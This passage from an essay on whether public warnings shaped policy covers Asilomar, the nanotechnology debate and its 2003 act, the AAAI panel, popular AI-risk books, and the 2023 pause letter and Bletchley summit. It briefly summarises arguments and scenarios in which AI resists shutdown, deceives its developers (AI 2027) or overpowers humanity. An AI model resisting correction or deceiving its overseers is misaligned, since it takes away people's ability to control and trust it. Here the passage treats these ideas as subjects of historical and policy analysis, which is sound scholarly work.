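One reason was that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm changed their minds. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that new findings had convinced them that researchers could do the work in complete safety, and that they were now trying to head off the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had concluded that there was no serious risk of the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous germ. The early warnings had made these scientists prominent, which probably also gave their reassurances more weight.

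Legislators also disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules. Harvard, frustrated by Cambridge, lobbied for national standards that would override them. Sullivan found deep concern that a federal law might instead let states and cities impose stricter limits or ban the research. The visible conflict in Cambridge thus gave different scientists reasons to support or fear a federal law.

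Spivak and colleagues suggest other explanations. Legislators may not have understood the science, or they may have considered the ethical concerns minor compared with the benefits, which became easier to see when scientists used the technique to make human insulin in 1978. These explanations are compatible, and the article doesn't test which mattered most.

Although Congress did not act, its attention may still have had an effect. The threat of a harsher law could have encouraged scientists to comply with the NIH, which did not substantially relax the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978. But evidence that the research was safe was accumulating in the same years, and that alone could explain when the NIH relaxed them.

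### What Asilomar left out

Historians and sociologists have been much more critical of Asilomar than scientists have. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science and technology have long described it as insular self-regulation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves rather than any particular rule.

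The agenda was deliberately narrow. Peterson reports the criticism that participants discussed how to do the research safely but not whether anyone should do it. They also set aside its possible use in biological weapons. Berg drew up the final list of participants himself, and it included no one from ethics. Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation in the decision. The organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of it. They had invited one of its signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not attend. He suggested a younger scientist, whom they declined to invite because they wanted senior participants.

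The reporters' presence did little to widen the discussion, which left out weapons and workers' health. If they had published each evening, outsiders might have demanded answers on these subjects during the meeting. By the time the public could read about the omissions, the scientists had agreed on a text and the NIH was adopting it.

The narrow agenda was probably also one reason the participants reached any agreement. They had three and a half days and barely finished before lunch on the last day. Even Krimsky, who criticised the selection of participants and the treatment of dissent, conceded that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. Agreement would have been much harder to reach at a conference on whether humans should alter genes at all.

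Public attention intensified the debate over recombinant DNA and also broadened it, as people in local politics raised questions that Asilomar had left out. In Cambridge, Vellucci asked why Harvard should do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and residents later worried about what companies would pour into old wooden sewer pipes. These were questions about who would bear the risk, and expertise in molecular biology gave no one special authority to answer them.

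### Drexler, Joy and Smalley

Nanotechnology means making and using structures a few billionths of a metre across. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines of this size, which he called assemblers, that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could make almost anything could also make copies of itself. Drexler warned that if such copies spread in the wild and fed on living things, they could destroy the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

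Drexler thought a ban on nanotechnology would fail because less careful groups would carry on developing it, so he wanted responsible countries to develop it first and build defences.

The idea reached many more readers in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might reproduce themselves. He proposed giving up research into the most dangerous of these technologies. Joy was well known and had helped create important software, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of technology.

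Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, denied the danger was possible. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he raised two objections to assemblers. Their "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction takes place. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atoms they moved would stay bonded to them.

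*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Drexler wrote that his machines would not need the fingers Smalley had described, because they would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. He added that living cells already contained molecular machines that built complicated structures. Smalley answered that the machines in cells work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. If Drexler meant to do without water and enzymes, Smalley thought, he had no realistic chemistry to replace them. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning would control the reactions. Smalley remained unconvinced and ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about monsters that could not exist.

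Readers could see clearly what the two men disagreed about, but the exchange gave them little help in resolving it. Nobody had built an assembler, so neither man could point to an experiment that settled the matter, whereas biologists increasingly could, using laboratory strains of *E. coli*. A legislator without a background in chemistry would have had to decide which expert to trust.

### The nanotechnology act of 2003

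The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law two days after the exchange appeared. The published letters could not have influenced its text, because the Senate had passed the bill on 18 November and the House on 20 November. However, the earlier dispute between Drexler and Smalley, which had been public since 2001, could have influenced the people who drafted it.

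President Clinton announced the federal nanotechnology programme in January 2000, about three months before Joy's essay. Congress first funded it in fiscal year 2001, before it passed the act (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The programme therefore did not begin in response to alarm about self-replicating machines, and it continued despite Joy's call to give up research. The act authorised almost $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Less than 1 per cent of that was for the Environmental Protection Agency, although the other agencies could also fund safety research.

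Even so, the statute mentions the feared futures. One clause requires the programme to ensure that certain concerns "are considered", including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must do this through measures that include research on ethical and social questions and public discussions, such as citizens' panels. Another clause orders a one-time study of whether the country needs standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The study's subjects include "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature.

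It is unclear who persuaded Congress to include the AI clause. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for popular books that predicted machines more intelligent than people, testified at a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003. His appearance shows that a public reputation could help someone be heard by Congress on the subject, but not that he was responsible for the clause's wording.

The act also called for the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether "molecular self-assembly" could make materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when a crystal forms. Drexler had instead proposed machines that would put the molecules in place. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained that the law had left out his kind of molecular manufacturing, and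 warned that the country could be taken by surprise. The act called for a study of possible safeguards against self-replicating machines, but did not explicitly include the question of whether Drexler's method could produce them.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the kind of manufacturing systems Drexler proposed would be able to do, and it recommended experiments to find out. The review gave politicians no reason either to regulate such machines or to dismiss them.

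The clause on self-replicating machines is still in the United States Code. Congress has since changed the review that included the study from every three years to every four, so the law still requires the one-time study as part of the "first quadrennial review", long after the council published its report. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that many of the act's provisions have no end date, but its funding authorisations ran only to fiscal year 2008. Neither the clause on self-replicating machines nor the one on AI gave an agency power to license or stop any research.

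The act counts as a binding decision on the ladder of uptake, but it requires the government to do little about the catastrophic risks beyond thinking about them. Someone searching for laws that mention superhuman AI would find this one, passed 19 years before ChatGPT, and could easily overestimate how seriously Congress had taken the idea.

### Why the outcomes differed

At Asilomar, the biologists disagreed about the danger but could agree to postpone some experiments and move others into safer laboratories. The people who took self-replicating machines seriously did not agree on what to ask for. Joy wanted to give up the research, Drexler wanted to guide it, and Smalley thought neither was necessary.

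A funding agency could also act on the biologists' proposal without waiting for Congress. Federal agencies funded nanotechnology research too, so public funding alone can't explain the difference. The NIH could attach conditions to experiments that scientists were already doing or planning. The nanotechnology programme had no comparable experiments to restrict, so if an agency had announced strict rules for self-replicating machines in 2003, no laboratory would have had to change anything.

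The same difference affected local politics. Harvard's laboratory was at a known site, so people who lived nearby could ask where its air and waste would go. The machines debated in nanotechnology might never exist, and a mayor had no building permit to withhold. Visibility seems to have most affected decisions where critics could connect an expert dispute to something a public body already controlled.

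Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Peterson points out that the DNA debate took place when opposition to the Vietnam War had already made many Americans question the role of science in society. The politicians were also different, and by 2003 the government had an established programme that it wanted to expand. The lack of rules on self-replicating machines isn't necessarily a failure either, because if Smalley was right, there was nothing to regulate. Fredrickson similarly insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared.

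The debate about AI resembles both cases. Companies already run systems that outsiders can test, just as biologists already had experiments that the NIH could classify. But experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all, as Drexler and Smalley disagreed about assemblers. Private companies build most frontier models with their own money, so a government cannot simply repeat what the NIH did in 1975. Biogen is a closer precedent. Federal grant conditions did not bind it, and it had to follow Cambridge's rules only because the city had passed a law.

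## Books and scenarios about AI written for general readers

Drexler and Joy wrote about their fears of nanotechnology for general readers, and since 2014 several writers have done the same with AI. An earlier discussion of AI's dangers, held mostly among AI researchers, is a useful starting point for judging what publicity added.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US association of AI researchers. He set up a panel of leading computer scientists to consider the long-term effects of their field. AAAI asked the panel to examine public anxieties about AI and whether the field needed research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

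The members talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. They chose the site partly to recall the biologists' conference held there in 1975. That conference had admitted 16 journalists, but the AI researchers met in private.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the discussions that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had chaired the panel with Horvitz. Most members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, and liability when an autonomous system causes harm. But they also wanted more research on how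 to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted "intelligence explosion" defined precisely enough that the idea could be studied.

Horvitz and Selman thought their situation was very different from that of the biologists in 1975. The biologists had halted experiments and urgently needed rules for resuming them, whereas AI researchers were somewhat disappointed by their own progress. The panel therefore had no experiments to postpone, and its interim report proposed nothing to a legislature or agency.

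The press presented the panel as more worried than it was. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), published a few weeks before the interim report, opened with scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Only later did it mention that they had generally discounted the idea of centralised superintelligences. Someone who read only the headline would have believed nearly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

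The panel had little visible effect on policy. Horvitz wanted a longer-lasting version of it, and in early 2014 he proposed a programme to Stanford University that would publish a report on AI and society every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among about 18 topics, but also asked whether premature anxiety about it might slow down valuable research. In 2016, seven years after the Asilomar meeting, a White House report mentioned both the panel and the Stanford study in a paragraph on attempts to forecast AI. The mention is evidence of attention, but not of influence on policy.

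However, this is a poor test of whether private deliberation works, because the panel mostly concluded that nobody needed to act on the extreme dangers. Officials who ignored the panel on that subject still did roughly what it advised.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might gain enough power to decide humanity's future. It would not necessarily share human values, because a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. People would therefore have to learn how to control such a machine before anyone built it, and might not get a second chance.

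In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk, and he publicly recommended the book two months later. That May, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) named Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking as prominent people who had recently voiced alarm.

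Some of the alarm about AI came before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the book can't be credited with all of it. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in the AI company DeepMind to keep an eye on a technology he thought might be dangerous. Hawking had also warned about highly intelligent machines before the book came out, in an article with Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Bostrom had made parts of his argument in academic papers for years, so he may have influenced some of these people earlier, but through expert circles rather than a popular book.

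Progress in the technology could also explain why AI researchers' views changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had seen no great urgency and had thought warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

In January 2015 many of those researchers attended a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group Tegmark had co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed it along with leading AI researchers. The letter mentions the AAAI panel as an earlier effort but not Bostrom's book, and it did not call for regulation. Its clearest result was the $10 million Musk gave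 the institute to fund research.

### The White House and the House of Commons in 2016

President Obama discussed superintelligence in a 2016 interview with *Wired* that also covered Bostrom's book. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes some of his answers. He mentioned conversations with people "like Elon Musk" and thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. But he expected general intelligence to take decades, if it emerged at all, and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), he also said in the interview that most people were worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity.

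Obama named Musk, whose wealth and fame gave him access to the president. If the book influenced Obama, it probably did so partly through readers like Musk.

Obama's officials had meanwhile held public workshops on AI and invited written comments. On 12 October 2016 they published their conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which fairly described the fear that AI would design better AI until machines exceeded human understanding and people lost control or died out. The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and funding research on longer-term capabilities.

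The council's argument depends heavily on its view that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. If dangerous systems might arrive much sooner, the two sets of policies would differ, because a government that expected such systems would want the legal power to stop a company before it needed that power.

Several of the 23 recommendations still addressed the longer term. The council wanted a group of federal agencies to watch for milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials, and it wanted AI professionals to develop a discipline of safety engineering. It also wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach such milestones, but none of the recommendations obliged companies to do anything. The focus on milestones resembles Obama's interest in benchmarks, though researchers had also discussed milestones at the workshops.

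The council's reference list includes a survey of AI researchers by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, but not *Superintelligence*. When the council discussed fears of extinction, it referred to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" without naming them.

One of the book's critics brought it into the official record. The White House received 161 written comments, and MIRI published extracts from some that dealt with safety or the long-term future. MIRI had submitted comments itself and chose the extracts, so they don't show how opinion was divided among all respondents. The table gives five of the extracts.

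| Respondent | Advice to the White House |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Support four research topics, including how to stop a system that has an incentive to resist interruption |
| Stephen Smith, AAAI | Fund safety engineering, but recognise that most AI researchers doubt the superintelligence in Bostrom's book |
| Sven Koenig, a computing society's AI group | Demystify AI, because the media feature celebrities who are not experts and parts of the public have become afraid |
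| Ryan Hagemann, Niskanen Center | Avoid alarming language when nobody can quantify the risk |
| Manuel Beltran, Boeing | Study the ethics of human-level AI, which has doubtful benefits and ominous consequences |

Bostrom and Smith disagreed about whether superintelligence was a realistic prospect, but both asked for research on making AI safe. Smith even suggested the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. The council could therefore support safety research without deciding who was right about superintelligence, though the shared request left out what was distinctive about Bostrom's warning. The biologists at Asilomar had similarly agreed on precautions despite disagreeing about the danger.

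The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report on the same day. It had decided to study AI because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy. This reason does not suggest that the book prompted the inquiry.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint written submission from the Future of Humanity Institute and three allied groups. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of Bostrom's fellow researchers at the institute, also answered the members' questions, and the institute later publicised the committee's use of his evidence.

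The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) cites Cotton-Barratt as an authority on present problems. It quotes him on how little anyone understood about how DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, and on protecting the privacy of patients' data. When it raises the prospect of highly intelligent machines, it quotes the article by Hawking and his co-authors. It also mentions work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", apparently the same research Bostrom had described to the White House as a collaboration between his institute and DeepMind.

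The committee recommended a standing commission on AI to identify principles for developing the technology, advise the government and encourage public dialogue. This was a formal proposal, but the committee justified it by the need to coordinate work on social, ethical and legal questions such as bias and transparency. Bostrom's own argument had led to nothing more formal than a position stated in Washington, which was that the argument should hardly affect policy.

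### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in California, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. The story was free online and circulated widely.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research, so each generation helps build the next. China steals one of the models and joins the race. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to slow down. In one ending they continue because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other they pause, build a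 system they can understand, and keep control, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project said it was not recommending everything in the second ending.

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read the scenario, which he mentioned in May 2025 to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause and the United States could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also suggested that the pope could offer moral leadership on AI that the government was less able to provide.

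*AI 2027* reached Vance directly and got his attention, but it is much harder to find a change in his position. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. His concern about China in May was consistent with that speech. He sounded less confident when he admitted he did not know whether a pause was possible, but the speech had not addressed that question.

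In July the Trump administration published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, that supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Kokotajlo's group would have welcomed that support, but Trump had ordered the strategy in January, before the scenario came out, and many other people had asked for such research. The timing alone is no evidence that the scenario affected the text.

It is also unclear whether Vance drew the wrong lesson from the scenario. The leaders in its first ending continue developing AI because they fear China, and Vance named the same fear as an obstacle to pausing. He accepted that part of the story without saying how he would avoid its result. James Miller predicted in 2013 that two countries might both rush to develop AI even if each understood the danger, and the scenario describes this trap vividly without showing either country a way out.

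### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It is shorter and easier to read than *Superintelligence*, and it states its conclusions with much more certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train modern AI systems without knowing what goals the systems acquire. They conclude that a superintelligent system would almost certainly have goals its makers did not intend, and that it would defeat people who got in its way.

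*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Governments would monitor the advanced chips used to train AI, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. A legislator could turn parts of this proposal into a bill, which was not possible with most of what Nick Bostrom had written. But the proposal goes far beyond what any government has been willing to adopt, and officials who think extinction is unlikely would have little reason to consider it.

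The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Entertainers endorsed it, as did people who had held senior government posts, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, who had worked on the National Security Council. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended it but said he remained sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction.

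These endorsements are weak evidence of persuasion because publishers send out advance copies and print only the favourable replies. Shanahan's is more informative because he disagreed with the conclusion but still thought the argument was worth considering. All three had left the posts that made them influential, though current officials may still consult them.

The *Guardian* reviewed the book favourably, while the reviews in the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and *New Scientist* were hostile. Officials who read a hostile review still learn that the book exists, but the review also gives a staff member an easy reason not to show the book to a legislator.

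Sales and endorsements show that the book received attention, mostly outside government. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal to ban superintelligence is close to the book's central demand, but this is not evidence that the book led to it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Anyone drafting a ban in 2026 could have taken the idea from that statement, from campaigners, or from the alarming incidents of that summer.

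### Did the books persuade anyone with power?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) believe that popular writing has given existential risk too much political influence. They cite earlier research finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they argue that well-known figures such as Musk and Bostrom bring alarming claims attention and political power. For their own study, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, but they did not measure what policymakers read or decided. Their main examples of official action come from 2023 and later, after the release of ChatGPT and that year's public letters. Their account is hard to reconcile with the reports of 2016, when officials in Washington had heard the argument and explicitly declined to base policy on it.

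Supporters of popular books can reply that a book might influence policy even if it convinces only a few readers with money or access, who then persuade others in private. The best example is Elon Musk. After *Superintelligence* came out, he funded research and spoke to the president, and the subject became more respectable. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the book, would have had trouble doing any of this alone.

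Musk was already worried before the book appeared, and Vance kept the position he already had. People choose which books to read, and someone who finds the idea of dangerous machines absurd is unlikely to finish 300 pages about them. A book can still give arguments and a vocabulary to readers who half believe its thesis, which would make their worry easier to act on. But it would be nearly impossible to tell what they did because of the book from what they would have done anyway.

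Sam Altman's case suggests a more troubling kind of influence. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and praised *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Less than a week later he called for governments to regulate its development. In May he wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI.

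Altman had other motives, including ambition and commercial interest, and he might have started an AI company without reading Bostrom. But his reasoning follows easily from the book's premises if one also believes that nobody can prevent the technology. Drexler had reasoned the same way about nanotechnology when he urged responsible countries to develop it first. Bostrom warns that whoever builds superintelligence may control the future or destroy it, and a confident reader can take the chance of control as a reason to build it.

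In his 2016 comments to the White House, Hagemann cited the newly founded OpenAI as evidence that private companies were already thinking seriously about the dangers of AI, and urged the government not to interfere.

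## The public warnings of 2023 and what governments did

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, more than a thousand people had signed a letter asking AI companies to pause.

The release of ChatGPT makes it hard to judge how much the expert warnings of 2023 influenced what governments did about AI that year, and it is the main confounding event. It may have worried officials as much as any expert did. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) links a significant increase in attention to AI with the release of tools like ChatGPT in 2022, before the 2023 warnings began. ChatGPT also alarmed some of the experts, including Bengio, so it could influence governments through them as well as directly. A politician quoting a warning, or an account from someone who took part in a decision, would be better evidence of the warnings'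 influence than the fact that government action followed them.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter, and Yudkowsky responds in *TIME* |
| 30 March | A reporter asks the White House about both |
| 1 May | Hinton explains in public why he has left Google |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
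| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
| 26 October | Rishi Sunak quotes it and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

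### The pause letter reaches the White House

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, that laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also asked governments to create new regulators dedicated to AI, set rules on liability for harm, and increase public funding for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

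Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *TIME* he argued for an indefinite halt, because solving the safety problem might take decades.

On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter, including her own, and her added comment, "We have seen the letter."

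Jean-Pierre's answer is direct evidence that the letter had reached the White House within days, but not that it affected policy. She mentioned the comprehensive process five times and announced nothing, and the blueprint she cited predated ChatGPT. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* described the administration as largely on the sidelines. Yudkowsky's bluntness helped get his view into the briefing room, but it also made the subject easier to treat as a joke.

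Biden met advisers the following week to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 4/04/23 Transcript* (2023), he planned to tell companies that they must make sure products are safe before releasing them, and to repeat his call for a privacy law. Only the timing links the meeting to the letter, and the White House may have scheduled the meeting before the letter came out.

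None of the leading companies paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Even an official who agreed with the signatories would have struggled to act on their main demand. The US government had no agency with clear power to stop a company from training a model, and no tested way to check whether companies in other countries had stopped.

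### Hinton leaves Google and Altman goes to the Senate

Hinton told the *New York Times* on 1 May that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Three days later, Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Boak (2023), in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*, connects the meeting with initiatives to protect people's rights and safety. Officials must have started work on those before 1 May, so Hinton's departure can hardly explain them. But leaving Google did allow him to act as a critic without an employer to protect, and reporters and politicians sought his opinion for years afterwards.

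At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman proposed that a new agency license the most capable AI models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the pause letter, testified beside him. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, had opened the hearing by playing a recording of software imitating his voice and reading words that ChatGPT had written. His demonstration is good evidence that the technology itself had caught his attention.

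Blumenthal also read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's survival. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, a more familiar problem and Blumenthal's own biggest fear. Congress did not create the agency Altman described.

### One sentence for two different policies

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that another group of business leaders and academics issued a warning two months after the pause letter. In a single sentence, they said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the warning, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for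 AI Safety, told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The pause letter told companies and governments what to do and set a deadline. The extinction statement named a priority but proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. Politicians could also endorse it without promising anything specific.

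Von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then asked members to adopt the AI Act, an EU-wide law regulating AI, as soon as possible. She proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In the same part of the speech, she promised AI start-ups access to Europe's most powerful public computers.

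The quotation shows that the statement had reached von der Leyen or her speechwriters. The statement had much less to do with the law she was promoting, the AI Act, because the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. It is more likely to have influenced her call for a body like the IPCC, though the signatories had not asked for one. The AFP report in The Peninsula (2023) gave another reason for her concern, linking leaders' worries to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT and image generators. AFP also left out the word "extinction" when it shortened her quotation, so readers of that sentence learned only that AI should be a global priority.

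Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same sentence on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but drew a different conclusion about law. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Instead, Britain would build its own capacity to test AI models. Like von der Leyen, he proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

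The same sentence thus appeared in one speech for passing a law quickly and in another against doing so. This flexibility probably helped it spread among politicians. It also makes quoting the statement a poor sign of what a government will do next.

### Britain's change of course

In March 2023 the British government presented AI mainly as an economic opportunity. Its white paper on AI regulation, published on 29 March, proposed no new law and left existing regulators to apply broad principles. Seven months later the government hosted a summit on the most extreme dangers of AI.

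Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, examined this change as a case of ideas influencing policy, and found that the UK was responding to a perceived crisis and to a frame that presented AI as a threat to humanity. In Cheung's account, the release of generative AI models started the alarm, and the frame then gave policymakers a way to understand it. This would explain why Britain responded to chatbots by building an institute to test frontier models rather than, for example, making new rules on copyright or cheating in schools. Such an analysis can show that the new policy fits the frame, but it can't show what Britain would have done if nobody had published the letters.

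The timing of events complicates the claim that the public warnings influenced the government. The government had already announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March, before the pause letter, and gave the taskforce £100 million in April. Sunak met privately with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before all three signed the extinction statement, and the joint account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats".

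The public statement may still have mattered to Sunak, because citing hundreds of experts helps a prime minister justify spending money on an unfamiliar danger. He cited them in October, and argued that because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". This is the clearest statement by a head of government in 2023 that the warnings were a reason for policy. However, a politician who had decided for other reasons would also justify the decision this way, and a few paragraphs later Sunak boasted that leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters.

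Sunak told his audience that there was a "real debate" and that some experts thought humans would never lose control of AI. His government's own paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but noted that many experts considered one highly unlikely. The government said the paper was not a statement of policy. Sunak thought the possible consequences were serious enough to justify research and testing despite the dispute, but he also used the uncertainty as an argument against legislation. The visible disagreement did not stop the government from acting, though it may have made research and testing, a weaker response than legislation, easier to defend.

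At least one signatory of the warnings also took a government role. In June, Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead the taskforce. In April he had written a widely read newspaper essay about the race to build what he called God-like AI. The publicity may have helped him get the job, but officials could also have known him through his investments in AI companies and the annual report on the industry that he had written for years.

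Think tanks were calling for similar changes. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged the government to have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister and to dissolve the AI Council. Its case rested mainly on AI's economic importance, which it compared with that of electricity and the internet. A minister could support a stronger taskforce for this reason without believing that AI might cause extinction.

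### Bletchley Park

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their new models before release.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* traces three aims to the Bletchley summit. The organisers wanted to build scientific agreement about the risks, which led to an international report on AI safety. They also wanted companies to present and improve their own safety frameworks, and they hoped to start cooperation between countries on dangers that cross borders.

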